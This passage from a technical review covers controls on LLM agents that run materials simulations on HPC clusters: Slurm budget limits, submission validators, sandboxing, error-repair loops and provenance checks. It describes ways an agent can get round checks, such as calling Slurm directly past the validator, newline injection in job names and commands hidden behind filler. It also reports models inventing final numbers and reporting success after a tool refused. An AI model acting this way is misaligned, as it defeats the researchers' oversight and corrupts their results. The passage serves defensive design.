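
By default, Slurm keeps a job in the queue even if it exceeds one of these QOS limits on its own. An agent could treat this as an ordinary delay and wait for days. Setting the DenyOnLimit flag makes Slurm reject such a job at submission, so the execution layer can detect the problem immediately.

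The total budget also behaves in an unexpected way. Slurm gradually forgets past use, because it employs the same records to share the machine fairly among users. With a half-life of one week, for example, 10,000 node-hours used today would count as only 5,000 a week from now. A long campaign could then continue at a rate of

18,000 × ln 2 ≈ 12,500 node-hours per week

without ever reaching the limit. The NoDecay flag on the QOS turns this off. SchedMD also offers an option called "safe", which starts a job only if the remaining budget covers the job's full time limit. Without it, Slurm starts jobs until the budget runs out and then kills those still running, which wastes the time they have already used.

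Slurm does not enforce the campaign's limits unless administrators have turned on enforcement in its configuration, and enforcement is off by default. Other limits in the configuration can also override the campaign's. For example, a limit set by the partition's own QOS generally takes precedence, where the partition is the group of nodes that a job runs on. The simplest precaution is to set a tiny budget first, submit a few test jobs and confirm that Slurm blocks them.

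To stop a campaign that has gone wrong, an administrator can delete the association it runs under, which is the database entry that links a user to an account on a cluster. According to SchedMD, this immediately cancels all of the association's running and waiting jobs. Lowering a limit affects only jobs that have not yet started.

These settings are useful partly because researchers normally can't change them, so an agent with a researcher's permissions can't either. But the group has to ask the computing centre for them in advance, and a centre may not want to create a QOS for every campaign.

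### When the agent can go around the checks

A system with optional checks shows why independent limits are needed. *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) describes a coding agent that runs on a researcher's laptop and reaches clusters through the researcher's login. The language model runs on its developer's servers and never holds a password. However, the agent can use an ordinary shell under the researcher's account, so the model can run almost any command through the agent.

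ASCEND's submission tool, hpcrun, has a validator that applies fixed rules to each request. Liu and colleagues tested it with 30 forbidden requests and 14 legitimate ones. The validator rejected 29 of the forbidden requests and held the other for human approval because it asked for 10 node-hours, above the automatic approval threshold of 8. Some of the requests were deliberate tricks. One put a line break in the job name so that the rest of the name would act as a new line of the job script. Another hid a forbidden command behind six megabytes of filler. A template with free-text fields is open to the same kind of trick, so it should accept only values from a list.

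The validator also rejected 3 of the 14 legitimate requests. It searches for forbidden words regardless of context, and all three files contained a comment or instruction describing something users must not do.

These results apply only to requests that go through hpcrun. The agent can also call Slurm's submission command directly, and it did so in all four scientific cases that Liu and colleagues report, so the validator did not check those jobs. Instead, the agent received the site's rules as written instructions, and a human supervised. The budget threshold applies to each request separately because the team has not yet implemented a running total, so an agent could submit a thousand jobs of 7 node-hours each without triggering it.

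Liu and colleagues also compared the ASCEND agent with a general coding agent that had the same site documentation. Each agent prepared job submissions for five requirements, twice, and succeeded every time, so the special interface brought no measurable improvement. An earlier version of the scoring program had given ASCEND 10 out of 10 and the general agent 6, but the team corrected it after finding that it was unfairly strict with ordinary shell scripts. With only ten attempts each, the test could have missed a modest difference, but it suggests that a capable model can often write a compliant job script from clear documentation. The main reason to restrict submission is then to guard against the model's occasional mistakes, which such a small test is unlikely to include.

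### What a running job can still do

Even a validator that nobody can bypass checks only the job request. As Liu and colleagues point out, a program that runs as a batch job has all the permissions of the user's account unless something else restricts it. A job approved for one node and two hours can delete files in the project directory, overwrite the results of other jobs or, on many clusters, submit more jobs.

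The danger depends on who wrote the program. In the water example, a person wrote the function, and the model supplied only numbers. The full LARA-HPC system lets the model write the Python function, since Dawson and colleagues consider fixed tools too restrictive for research. The model still has no shell on the cluster, but remotemanager runs its code there, and Python code can start a shell. A dry run offers little protection, because it replaces only the DFT program and runs any other commands in the function as written, on the user's own workstation.

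After a job starts, Slurm still stops it when its time runs out and counts any further jobs it submits under the same account towards the same budget. But Slurm's resource limits do not control which files a job touches, so the group also needs ordinary isolation. The jobs can run in a container with read-only access to the input files and write access only to its own output directory, or under a separate cluster account with no access to the group's other data. Dawson and colleagues list this kind of sandbox as a requirement for future systems.

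Fixed workflow modules remove much of this risk because every job runs the same DFT code and surrounding scripts, which people have tested. Isolation then mainly guards against bugs, such as two jobs writing to the same directory.

### Thousands of simulations from a few tool calls

LARA-HPC's examples involve only a few calculations. Pham and colleagues provide evidence from a much larger campaign. They screened metal-organic frameworks on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory that is one of the largest in the United States.

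In the planner-executor system, the executor agents call tools that create tasks for Parsl instead of running the simulations themselves. Parsl distributes the tasks over the available nodes and starts a new one whenever a processor becomes free. A single tool call can create a whole set of simulations, and the executors can request another set before the first finishes. When all the results are in, another agent ranks the materials using data analysis tools.

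In the first of two tests, the group increased the number of materials along with the number of nodes, keeping nine frameworks per node and two simulations per framework. Each simulation took between 1,600 and 4,400 seconds. The total time stayed between about 5,500 and 8,000 seconds from 1 node to 256, so the system did not slow much as work and nodes increased together.

In the second test, the group ran the shortened simulations mentioned earlier for all 5,591 frameworks, 11,182 simulations in total, on 8 to 256 nodes. Ideally, doubling the number of nodes would halve the time. The system came close to this up to 32 nodes, but its efficiency fell to 64.9% at 256 nodes. The campaign ran about 21 times faster there than on 8 nodes, using 32 times as many nodes.

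Pham and colleagues don't break down the loss, but some of it is to be expected with any workflow manager. Each node had about 1,400 simulations to run when there were 8 nodes, but only about 44 when there were 256. With so few, some processors finish and sit idle while others complete the longest simulations. Fixed delays, including those caused by the language model, also take up a larger share of a shorter run.

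Those delays were small. All the model calls and the coordination between agents took about 60 to 90 seconds per run, or less than 2% of the total time in the first test. A simpler design shows why this matters. Suppose an agent had to make one model call for each simulation, one after another, and each call took five seconds. The calls alone would take

11,182 × 5 s = 55,910 s, or about 15.5 hours.

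The simulations could overlap with the calls, but most of the supercomputer would still be idle. If each simulation lasts 3,000 seconds and a new one starts every 5 seconds, at most about 600 can run at once, however many nodes are available. The largest run in the first test had 4,608 simulations. At one job every 5 seconds, the 9,000 spinel jobs would need 12.5 hours of model calls, which would only repeat a decision already in the approved plan.

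The system's reliability was less impressive. Of 25 runs, 4 failed because the model, gpt-oss-120b, gave a tool invalid arguments, which ended the whole workflow. The group restarted each failed run from the original request. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be from about 6% to 35%. The model is free and can run on a laboratory's own machines, as it did at Argonne. This avoids charges from commercial providers and keeps the data on site. Stronger models might fail less often, but the group did not test any.

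A failure of this type is visible, but the language-model executors could also enter a valid but incorrect value, because they fill in the arguments that determine each simulation. The user's prompt gave the saturation pressure of water as 3,200 Pa, so 60% and 10% humidity correspond to 1,920 and 320 Pa. If an executor passed 2,920 Pa instead of 1,920, or 200,000 cycles instead of two million, Parsl would schedule the simulations as usual and the results would look normal. Pham and colleagues do not report a check for such errors.

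Their architecture therefore keeps the model from accessing the scheduler but still lets it supply the settings. With little extra code, the server could read the temperature, pressures and number of cycles from the approved plan and add them to every task, so that an executor supplied only the list of frameworks. The executors would then have almost nothing left to decide, and an ordinary loop over the list could replace them.

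## Responding to failed runs and revising the plan

Some faults appear only when the jobs run. For example, a relaxation may turn a spinel into another crystal structure, which no validator or dry run can detect beforehand. The execution layer can find such faults early by running a small pilot batch of materials through the whole workflow before the rest.

### What a pilot batch can reveal

For the spinels, a pilot of 60 materials takes 180 jobs, or about 120 node-hours if each job lasts 40 minutes. If a fault affects 5% of the materials, each random pick has a 95% chance of missing it. The chance that the pilot includes at least one affected material is therefore

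1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954

or 95.4%. Rarer faults escape more easily. If a fault affects 1% of the materials, the same pilot includes a case only 45% of the time, and the group would need about 300 materials to reach 95%.

Including an affected material in the pilot helps only if a check detects the fault. If a check detects half of the affected results, the chance of discovering the fault in the 60 pilots falls from 95% to 78%. If nothing tests for the fault, the chance is zero, however large the pilot. The group should therefore examine the pilot results more closely than it could examine all 3,000. It can repeat some calculations with stricter settings, compare band gaps with published values, and inspect the magnetic moments of the iron and cobalt spinels.

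Random sampling also tends to miss rare types of material. If only ten of the 3,000 spinels contain a particular element, a random sample of 60 has about an 18% chance of including at least one. The group can add a few materials by hand, such as the largest cell and one spinel for each unusual element. It should count these separately, because only the random picks give a fair estimate of the failure rate.

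### Failures that a fixed rule can repair

Software can repair a failure by following a rule if the cause is clear from the log and there is a known fix that doesn't change what the calculation measures. Other failures need a new plan.

| What happens in the pilot | Response |
|---|---|
| A node breaks down during a job | Rule: submit the same job again |
| A relaxation reaches its 100 steps while the forces are still falling | Rule: restart from the last atomic positions |
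| The self-consistency loop oscillates | Rule: blend in each new density more slowly |
| A relaxation destroys the spinel structure | New plan: decide whether the material still belongs in the campaign |
| Many iron spinels converge to the wrong magnetic state | New plan: change how the module starts the calculation |

Programs were repairing failed runs by rule long before language models were used as planners. *High-throughput electronic band structure calculations* (2010) describes AFLOW, a program that reads VASP's error message, corrects the relevant parameters and restarts the run. Some failures, such as queue errors, are unrelated to the physics. *MPInterfaces* (2016), which presents a package for screening interfaces between materials, gives a queue error rate of up to 10% on large clusters.

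A widely used tool for such repairs is Custodian, from the Materials Project, which maintains a large public database of computed materials. *Custodian* explains that a 1% error rate over hundreds of thousands of jobs would leave thousands of failures, too many for people to handle one by one. Each rule is an error handler with a "check" function that looks for one kind of error and a "correct" function that changes the input and returns a record of the error and the action taken. Custodian then reruns the job and logs the correction.

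Some handlers run during the job, every five minutes by default, and can stop it early. Others run when it ends. The Materials Project's reference page *custodian.custodian module* also describes limits that users can set on the number of corrections per run, job or handler. If a handler detects an error it cannot fix, Custodian normally stops and reports the error.

A correction that suits one calculation can harm a campaign. One handler in Materials Project's *custodian.vasp.handlers module* reduces the smearing width when the smearing term in the energy exceeds 1 meV per atom. That is sensible for a single metal, but the spinel module fixes the smearing for the whole campaign. The group would have to leave this handler out or apply the new width to all the materials.

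A group also needs to choose error handlers separately for each stage. In *Errors with VASP*, a thread on a materials science forum, a user posted a log in which Custodian responded to an error by switching VASP to another algorithm and deleting the saved charge density and wavefunctions. In a static calculation, the deletion only adds time, but a band-structure job would lose the charge density it needs from the previous stage.

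A workflow needs rules for when to stop retrying a failed calculation as well as rules for repairing it. In the MC3D workflow, Huber and colleagues placed each calculation in a loop that restarts it after a failure. The loop ends if two calculations in a row fail without triggering an error handler, or if the number of attempts passes a maximum. An unhandled failure therefore leads to one more attempt, provided the maximum has not been reached. The loop is now a standard component of AiiDA, and developers have adapted it to many simulation codes.

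### GENIUS: a model repairs the input, a program controls the attempts

Handlers cover only the errors someone anticipated, and a language model that writes simulation inputs makes many others. *GENIUS* (Soleymanibrojeni, Aydin and colleagues, 2026) lets models propose the repairs, but a finite-state machine controls the process. A finite-state machine is a program that is always in one of a few defined states, such as "run the input" or "attempt a correction", and moves between them by fixed rules.

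GENIUS first searches a structured version of the Quantum ESPRESSO documentation, with 247 entries and 330 links between them, and assembles a template of suggested parameters. A model uses the template to write an input file, which Quantum ESPRESSO runs. If the run crashes, GENIUS looks up the documentation that matches the error message, and the model edits the file. After three failed repairs, a state machine gives the original template to a second model, and later to a third, presumably stronger one. If all three fail, it records a failure and stops. The models never have direct access to the system that submits jobs.

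GENIUS's first input worked for 42 of 295 test requests written by chemists and physicists (14.2%). Its repair loop recovered 193 of the remaining 253 (76.3%), which brought the total to 235, or about 80%.

An input counted as a success if Quantum ESPRESSO could read it and run for up to 60 seconds without crashing. Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues state that passing this test doesn't show that the input is scientifically optimal or what an expert would have chosen. A calculation that omitted spin polarisation for a magnetic spinel could pass, and so could one whose self-consistency loop would never converge.

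They also conclude that retries soon stop helping much. In their fitted curve, each attempt's share of all successes falls from about 18% for the first input to about 7% for late repairs, but fewer requests remained unsolved each time. Counts reconstructed from the curve instead show that, with the strongest model, each of the first seven repair attempts fixed roughly 12 to 16% of the requests that were still failing, and the last two fixed about 20%.

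By this measure, additional attempts kept improving the results, which is a reason for caution. A model allowed nine attempts has nine chances to find an input that runs for the wrong reason. For example, it may remove the setting that caused the crash even though the user had asked for it. LatticeMind reduces this risk by repairing inputs before anything runs and checking them against a contract. For calculations that need a lot of computing time, Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues recommend that a person review the draft before it reaches the scheduler, but their benchmark did not include this step.

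### AutoDFT: choosing settings after seeing earlier results

In *AutoDFT*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue against fixing everything in advance. The best settings for one step can depend on the result of the previous step, and different failures need different remedies. Even the right sequence of calculations may be unknown at the start, since only relaxation can show that some materials are magnetic.

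AutoDFT, which runs VASP, divides planning between two language-model agents. The first agent lists the steps, their purposes, their dependencies and the criteria for success. Its instructions are to leave out detailed numerical settings unless they are unavoidable. Before each step, the second agent reads the results so far and chooses the VASP settings and the k-point grid. Conventional code then writes the files and submits the job.

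A monitor checks the log every ten minutes using fixed rules and calls a model when something looks wrong. If a job fails, a recovery agent may change its settings and rerun it, up to three times. If the job converges, a reflector agent judges whether the result is physically plausible. The reflector can accept the result, repeat the step with stricter settings, or add, drop or replace later steps. Every step in the revised plan must still receive the files it needs. A workflow may have at most three revisions and 15 steps.

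The reflector can catch wrong results that a check for errors alone would miss. Nickel oxide, for example, is an insulator whose nickel atoms have magnetic moments that alternate in direction. The first relaxation converged normally but gave a band gap of zero, and the reflector rejected it. Over several further cycles, AutoDFT adjusted the Hubbard U, constrained the total magnetic moment and added a step to stabilise the insulating state. The final calculation gave a non-zero gap consistent with a reference calculation.

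#### What the benchmark supports

The benchmark has 34 tasks drawn from VASP's documentation. A task counts as a success if its outputs converge and pass validation checks. With GPT-5.2, AutoDFT solved 32 tasks (94.1%). A version in which the model wrote the plan, but settings came from templates and repairs followed fixed rules, solved 28 (82.4%). Hand-written workflows without a model solved 23 (67.6%). The full system also beat the version with fixed repair rules with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (29 tasks against 26) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (31 against 26).

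Further tests with Gemini help show where the gain comes from. The rates are averages over three runs, except for the version without the reflector, which ran once.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Plan from the model, settings from templates | 75.5% |
| Plan and all settings from the model, fixed at the start | 76.5% |
| The same, with a model repairing failed runs | 81.4% |
| Full AutoDFT without the reflector | 82.4% |
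| Full AutoDFT | 91.2% |

Without the reflector, the system still chose its settings step by step but did hardly better than a fixed plan with repairs. Restoring the reflector produced most of the remaining gain. This suggests that inspecting each result matters more than postponing the numerical choices, although one run of 34 tasks is too little evidence to be sure. The parts may also depend on one another, because the reflector's requests are useful only if something can change the settings.

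The comparison with hand-written workflows may overstate AutoDFT's advantage. In the GPT-5.2 tests, the fixed rules resolved only 1 of the 12 cases that needed recovery, whereas the MC3D handlers recovered more than half of the workflows that failed at first. The two sets of tasks differ, but a baseline with mature error handlers might have done considerably better.

Solving a task also does not guarantee an accurate number. On 20 materials from the Materials Project, errors against reference calculations averaged 0.26 to 0.80 eV for band gaps, depending on the model, and 0.29 to 0.41 eV per atom for formation energies. In the earlier example, an error of 0.06 eV per atom reversed the order of the two spinels. GPT-5.2 solved the most benchmark tasks but had the largest band-gap error, even when Yang and colleagues compared the models on the same 16 materials.

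#### What control is lost

In AutoDFT, nobody can approve the numerical settings at the start because they do not exist yet. Validators cannot compare them across materials until part of the campaign has run. The second planner's prompt includes advice to copy the cut-off from the calculation that supplied the charge density, but nothing enforces this or keeps the cut-off and Hubbard U the same for all the spinels.

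In the nickel oxide case, the reflector flagged the zero band gap as wrong because nickel oxide is a well-known insulator, and the system then changed settings until it obtained a gap. For an unfamiliar spinel, a zero gap might be correct. The same process could then make a metal look like an insulator, even though each correction would look reasonable in the record.

Computing time also becomes harder to predict. Compared with the version that used template settings, the full system raised the average time per task from 22.1 to 44.0 GPU-hours with GPT-5.2, but cut it from 37.2 to 14.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The limits on revisions prevent endless changes, but they can let bad results through. In the published algorithm, if the reflector asks for another revision after the third, the workflow accepts the result and moves on. A screening campaign should instead mark the material in such cases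 as failed.

A plan can allow for some of these discoveries without leaving the settings unspecified. For instance, it can require repeating the static calculation with the Stringent protocol for any spinel that turns out to be a metal. The approver then sees both branches, and the execution layer can reserve enough compute for the more demanding one.

### DREAMS-MOF: comparing results with expectations

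Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery*, present DREAMS, a system in which a model examines the results but the plan cannot change once execution has started. An unrelated DFT system has the same name, so Chen and Huang's system is called DREAMS-MOF here and the other DREAMS-DFT. Unlike DREAMS-MOF, DREAMS-DFT can insert missing calculations while a workflow runs.

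In its main study, DREAMS-MOF screened 64,071 metal-organic framework structures and narrowed them to 11 candidates for capturing carbon dioxide from wet flue gas. A coordinating agent assigns the work to four modules, which search the literature, check crystal structures, compute properties and run the screening.

Before each stage, the responsible module examines the data and drafts a plan with the tool settings, the order of the steps and the expected range of certain indicators, such as the share of structures that pass a check. The researcher can revise the plan before it runs. The system records every revision and requires a reason for any change to a threshold.

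Conventional tools then carry out the plan without the language model. For stages that need a lot of computation, they first process a few files to expose failures. After each step, the agent compares the indicators with the expected ranges and decides whether to continue. Fixed rules limit its discretion. A property calculator stops if its error rate exceeds a set limit, whatever the agent decides.

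#### The test with injected faults

Chen and colleagues tested whether the agent could notice faults that produce no error message. They took real results from three programs that check crystal structures and divided them into batches of 200 files. In three batches, they replaced the scores of 20 rejected structures with scores from accepted ones, so the bad structures passed. In six others, they added a false warning to 6 or 12 sound structures, which were then rejected. Another 15 batches contained only genuine results, some unusual enough to look faulty.

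Every system in the test received the normal range for each count, such as the number of files a program rejects. A system handled a faulty batch correctly if it held back all the altered files or reran the faulty check on the entire batch. It handled a genuine batch correctly if it held back no files and did not rerun any check on the entire batch.

The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faulty and genuine batches. A system that never intervenes gets every genuine batch right and every faulty one wrong, so it scores 0.5.

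| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules that rerun a check when a count leaves its range | Reran checks on many genuine batches |
| Model with the same evidence but no tools | Missed almost all the faults |
| Base agent with the same tools, free to decide what to inspect | 0.82 |
| DREAMS-MOF, which reviews every step and then the whole batch | 0.92 |

The rules could not distinguish a fault from unusual but genuine data, and the model without tools could not rerun anything to find out. The base agent could, but it often missed bad files among the accepted ones. DREAMS-MOF required a review after each check and reran a sample of the files behind any abnormal count. Its advantage over the base agent seems to come from this required procedure, since both used the same model and tools. DREAMS-MOF scored similarly when run with two other models.

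The test covered only nine faulty batches and two kinds of fault. Every faulty batch had at least one count outside its normal range, so the test did not include faults that leave all the counts normal. Reruns also always returned the correct result, because the researchers had stored it. In a real campaign, rerunning a DFT job with the wrong functional would reproduce the same wrong energy.

The main study shows how a fault can go undetected through such a cycle. DREAMS-MOF estimated heat capacities from vibrational calculations without first relaxing the structures with the same interatomic potential. Some vibrational frequencies were therefore imaginary, and the calculation omitted them. Chen and colleagues report that alternative treatments that include these frequencies would raise the heat capacities by 12 to 61%. A contract that required a relaxation before every vibrational calculation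 would have exposed the missing step before the run.

### Who may change what

No study has compared rules for changing a plan during a campaign. The division below is a judgement based on these systems, applied to the spinels.

| Decision | Changes it covers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Resubmit after a node failure; restart a relaxation from its last positions; adjust how the loop blends densities | The approved plan lists the repair, the job has attempts left, and the budget covers the rerun |
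| Back to the validators | Follow a branch that the plan already contains; correct a file path or a missing link | The validators recheck the remaining stages and compare settings across materials |
| A person | Change the functional, Hubbard U, cut-off rule, smearing or magnetic starting state; add or remove materials or stages; relax a check; raise the budget | The proposer gives a reason, the validators check the new version, and a person approves it before it runs |

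For any of these decisions, the model can diagnose the failure and propose a remedy, but the execution layer determines which row applies. It can do so by comparing the old and new plans field by field. If the model described a new Hubbard U as "a convergence fix", the comparison would still show that the field had changed. When a job runs out of attempts, the execution layer marks the material as unresolved and leaves its last result out of the ranking.

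Suppose 4 of the 60 random pilots are iron spinels with no band gap and implausible magnetic moments. That would suggest about 200 affected materials in the campaign, though there could well be fewer than 100 or more than 400. The execution layer puts all the iron spinels on hold. The model proposes starting the calculations with alternating magnetic moments, and an expert considers this reasonable. But the module's magnetic starting state belongs in the third row, so the change needs a new version of the plan, a validator check and approval. The group then runs a second pilot on iron spinels alone, including some that looked normal the first time. If the new starting state gives lower energies, the group applies it to every iron spinel.

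The full campaign also needs a failure limit that pauses it automatically. If 5% of materials fail in the pilot, the execution layer could release the rest in batches of 200 and pause whenever more than 20 in a batch fail. If the failure rate stayed at 5%, chance would trigger a pause in about one batch in a thousand, while a rise to 15% would nearly always trigger one. Jobs already running can finish during the pause, but no new jobs start until someone has found the cause.

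If the approved remedy changes a setting that affects energies or band gaps, the group can rerun the finished materials with the new setting or rank them separately. It should combine old and new results in one list only after testing that they agree.

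## Tracing reported results to approved runs and testing the limits

The final report can be wrong even if every run in a campaign follows the approved plan. A model that writes the report might give one spinel a band gap that no job computed, or rank 2,870 materials without mentioning that the other 130 failed. Validators and scheduler limits would not catch either mistake, because they apply to plans and jobs, not to the report.

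The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* lists errors from an early version of DREAMS-DFT, an agent system for density functional theory (DFT) studies. The model made up final numbers and inputs for later steps, and did arithmetic itself instead of using a tool. It also reported success after a tool had refused a request, and reused values that were no longer valid. The list gives no counts, so it shows that these errors occur but not how often.

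### Records that connect a number to its run

Provenance is the record linking a reported number to the inputs, code and runs that produced it. The record for one spinel's band gap needs at least six parts.

| Record | What it holds | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Approved plan | Version, materials, modules, settings and approver | Whether anyone approved this run |
| Exact inputs | The structure, settings file and pseudopotentials as the job read them | Whether the run followed the plan |
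| Code version | Versions of the DFT code and the workflow module | Whether a later update explains a difference |
| Job identifier | Slurm's job number and the number of the attempt | Whether the cluster really ran the job |
| Outputs | The files, their convergence status and a checksum of each | Whether the run converged and the files are unchanged |
| Link from the reported value | The file and field it came from, and any formula applied | Where the number came from |

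A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. A workflow manager such as AiiDA already keeps much of the information needed to trace a reported result to an approved run, but its database usually doesn't include the approval or the wording of the report.

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, print a sample record from Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. The record describes one step in a study of ethanol and gives the energy needed to break a carbon–hydrogen bond as about 98.6 kcal/mol. It also contains identifiers for the task, workflow and campaign, the values used and generated, the start and end times, the node name and the final status. The step lasted only 0.06 seconds, so it must have combined energies that earlier DFT runs had computed. To verify the number, a reader would have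 to find those runs too. The sample has no field for the code version, the Slurm job number or an approved plan, so a group would need to store those as well.

The links also have to identify the right version of the plan. Suppose the group reruns all the iron spinels with a new magnetic starting state. The old band gaps are still in the output files, so a report could cite them accurately and still mislead readers. Software can prevent this by accepting only values from runs under the current version.

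Omissions need a different check, because a missing result has no link to follow. The execution layer can start from the approved list and require the report to give a value for every material or a reason for its absence. For the spinels, 2,870 values and 130 failures account for all 3,000. The failures may still share a feature, such as containing iron, which would make the ranking unrepresentative.

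The simplest approach is for the model to write a reference to a stored result instead of typing the number, and for code to insert the value and its unit. This prevents the model from inventing a number, though it could still describe one wrongly.

### How DREAMS-DFT plans and records a study

DREAMS-DFT runs Quantum ESPRESSO and divides the work among three language-model agents. A supervisor plans the study, a DFT agent prepares and analyses the calculations, and an HPC agent handles the cluster.

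Only the supervisor can change the plan, by inserting, modifying or deleting a step. Before accepting an edit, the software checks that the assigned agent exists and has the tool the step requires. A step that produces a report must also name the quantities the report will contain. When a worker finishes, the software checks that the worker called the required tool. For a report, it also checks that every required quantity is present and equals the stored result. If not, it deletes the report and has the agent retry the step.

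The HPC agent reads the input files, proposes the resources for each job and records its proposal. It then submits the jobs to Slurm through pysqa, monitors them and retrieves the files. A language model still chooses the resources, so a group using this design would also need limits in Slurm.

Each tool result becomes an entry in a registry, with an immutable identifier. The entry holds the value, all the arguments of the call, the reason for each argument, and references to the earlier results the call relied on. The entries form a provenance graph in which the nodes are tool calls and the edges are references.

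One test case was to find the lattice constant of lithium, the side length of its repeating cell. DREAMS-DFT tested several cut-offs and chose one, did the same for the k-point spacing, and computed the energy at five cell volumes. A tool then fitted a curve to the five energies and found the volume where the energy is lowest. The graph for this case links the reported lattice constant to the fit, the five runs and the two tests used to choose their settings.

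Experts mark a parameter as sensitive if it strongly affects the validity of a result. In a production calculation, the agent must cite the earlier result that justifies each sensitive value. Code checks that the cited entry exists and that its value matches. A language model, called a judge, then checks whether the source is a sensible justification for the value. For example, it should reject a k-point spacing justified by a test of the cut-off. When a tool combines several results, another judge checks that the results have compatible settings.

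Two tools guard against numbers the agent makes up. The extraction tool accepts a value only if it appears exactly in the output the agent cites. The arithmetic tool verifies its inputs and rejects trivial formulas such as x + 0, which would make a chosen number look like a computed one.

The report judge makes the last check. A report must cite a registry entry for each number, and the judge traces that entry back through every call that contributed to it. Each earlier judge is shown only one call.

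### Results, and what the judge caught

DREAMS-DFT first computed the lattice constants of 27 elemental crystals. Its values differ from those human experts calculated with DFT by about 0.5% on average, and by at most 1.58%, for tin. The system's value is lower in 24 of the 27 cases, which suggests a common cause, such as a difference in settings, rather than unrelated mistakes.

The second problem was harder. A carbon monoxide molecule on the (111) surface of platinum can sit directly above one atom or in a hollow between three, known as the FCC site. Experiments find it above an atom, but common functionals favour the hollow, a disagreement known as the CO/Pt(111) puzzle. The adsorption energy for each position is

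E(ads) = E(CO on Pt) − E(CO) − E(Pt),

so all three energies must come from compatible calculations. With the PBE functional, DREAMS-DFT found that the hollow was favoured by 0.1078 eV, against 0.108 eV for a human expert. With LDA, a simpler functional, the values were 0.318 and 0.320 eV. It also sampled 2,000 related functionals, and the preference for the hollow held throughout the likely range. The record can thus be complete and the calculation correct while the answer still disagrees with experiment.

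On the PBE problem, the developers compared the system with its provenance checks, the same system without them, and two other agent systems. They ran each at least three times and counted 26 essential steps.

| System | Essential steps that succeeded | Error against the expert | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDCrow | 23% | No result | Not stated |
| ChemGraph | 46% | 389% | 3.0 million |
| DREAMS-DFT without the checks | 81% | 0.2% | 1.8 million |
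| DREAMS-DFT with the checks | 100% | 0.1% | 23.9 million |

In the third row, the tests of slab thickness and of the empty space above the slab had not converged, but the agent picked settings it considered reasonable and continued. The errors then partly cancelled in the subtraction, so the final answer was almost exactly right, and checking it alone would not have revealed the faulty steps.

The University of Michigan's project page for *DREAMS* is based on an older version and lists a 100% success rate for the system without the checks. The older percentages for all three systems match success counts out of 21 steps, and the newer ones match the same counts out of 26. The newer rate is therefore probably lower because the newer evaluation counts steps that the first one left out.

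With the checks on, the system caught several problems during the platinum study.

| Problem | What caught it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| None of the tested cut-offs had clearly converged | The selection tool refused to recommend one | The agent continued with a provisional 80 rydbergs (about 1,090 eV) |
| Later work relied on that provisional value | The report judge issued a warning | A longer test gave 95 rydbergs, and the system repeated the k-point and thickness tests |
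| Nobody had tested the empty space above the slab | The report judge rejected the first final report | The system tested it and repeated the production calculations |
| Some runs used different settings to help the self-consistency loop converge | The report judge issued a warning | The supervisor overrode it, because these settings do not change the converged energy |

The third case was partly a false alarm. The new test confirmed that the original spacing was adequate, though it also found one that needed less computation. The judge for individual calls had accepted the value, and only the report judge detected that no test supported it. In the last case the supervisor's reasoning was sound, and the record includes both the warning and the explanation. But a campaign should not let one language model dismiss another's warning about a setting that affects energies.

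The developers also tested the judge on 145 tool calls, of which 62 were sound and 83 each contained one planted defect. Claude Opus 4.8, the model they use as the judge, wrongly flagged 2 of the sound calls and missed 5 of the defective ones (6%). They had refined its rules on the same set of cases, so it would probably miss more defects in unfamiliar work. All five models they tried as judges came from Anthropic, which also supported the research.

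If a check breaks down for a technical reason, such as a lost connection, DREAMS-DFT continues without it. A screening campaign should stop instead, or at least mark the affected results as unchecked. Both benchmarks are well-known problems. The developers withheld the reference values from the system, but they acknowledge that a provenance record cannot rule out that what the model learned in training influenced the results.

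#### The limit of human review

The developers observe that even the lithium graph is close to the limit of what a person can practically review. The platinum study, with hundreds of registered calls, is well beyond that limit. Language models can do the checking, but this takes a lot of computation. In one platinum run, the judges made 1,444 calls. The lithium study used about 4.2 million tokens, and at that rate 3,000 spinels would need nearly 13 billion.

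Fixed workflow modules make the task much smaller because they give every spinel a graph of the same shape. An expert can study one graph thoroughly, and ordinary code can check whether the other 2,999 match it. People then need to look only at the exceptions, such as materials that went through repairs.

### Asking questions of the records

Someone still has to find the relevant records in a database of 9,000 jobs. Souza and colleagues built an agent for Flowcept that answers plain-English questions about a running workflow.

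The agent gives the language model a summary of the records, since a large campaign would produce far too many to include in full. The summary contains the field names, data types and a few example values, and the agent updates it as new records arrive. The model reads the summary and the question and writes a short database query. Conventional code runs the query and returns a table or a plot. The interface also displays the query, so a user can see what the agent looked up.

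Souza and colleagues wrote 20 questions about a small artificial workflow and had two language models score the resulting queries from 0 to 1. When GPT-4 wrote the queries, the average score depended heavily on the information in the prompt.

| Information in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Basic instructions only | 0.06 |
| Instructions, examples and the data summary | 0.56 |
| Instructions, examples and written guidelines | 0.92 |
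| All of these | 0.97 |

The guidelines are plain rules, such as which field to use when filtering by time. They improved the score more than the data summary did and used fewer tokens. However, the team had refined the guidelines over repeated tests, so the score of 0.97 may overstate how well the agent would handle new questions. Each scoring model also rated its own queries slightly higher than the other model's.

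In a trial using the ethanol study on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a scientist asked the agent ten questions, and it answered eight correctly or partly correctly. One of those eight answers labeled a bond energy as kJ/mol when the value was in kcal/mol, an error of a factor of 4.2. When asked how many atoms the original molecule has, the agent also counted the atoms in all the fragments and answered 81 instead of 9. Both answers would look normal in a report. Newer models may do better than these 2025 results, but someone should still read the agent's query before using the number.

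The agent works best on questions about single steps, such as which jobs failed or ran longest. Following a value back through several steps, such as tracing a spinel's band gap to its relaxation, is harder. Souza and colleagues say that supporting such searches in stored records needs significant additional work. Ordinary code can follow stored references reliably, so the model is more useful for exploring a campaign than for certifying its results.

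The records can also include the language model's prompts and responses. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends Flowcept to store these alongside the workflow's tasks, using an extension of W3C PROV, a standard vocabulary for provenance. A reader could then trace an odd setting to the exchange in which the model proposed it.

### An acceptance test

A group that wants to adopt one of these systems can test its limits before giving it a large allocation. The test below is based on the failures and safeguards described so far and is not an established standard. It should run under a separate project with a small budget, so a failed test wastes little.

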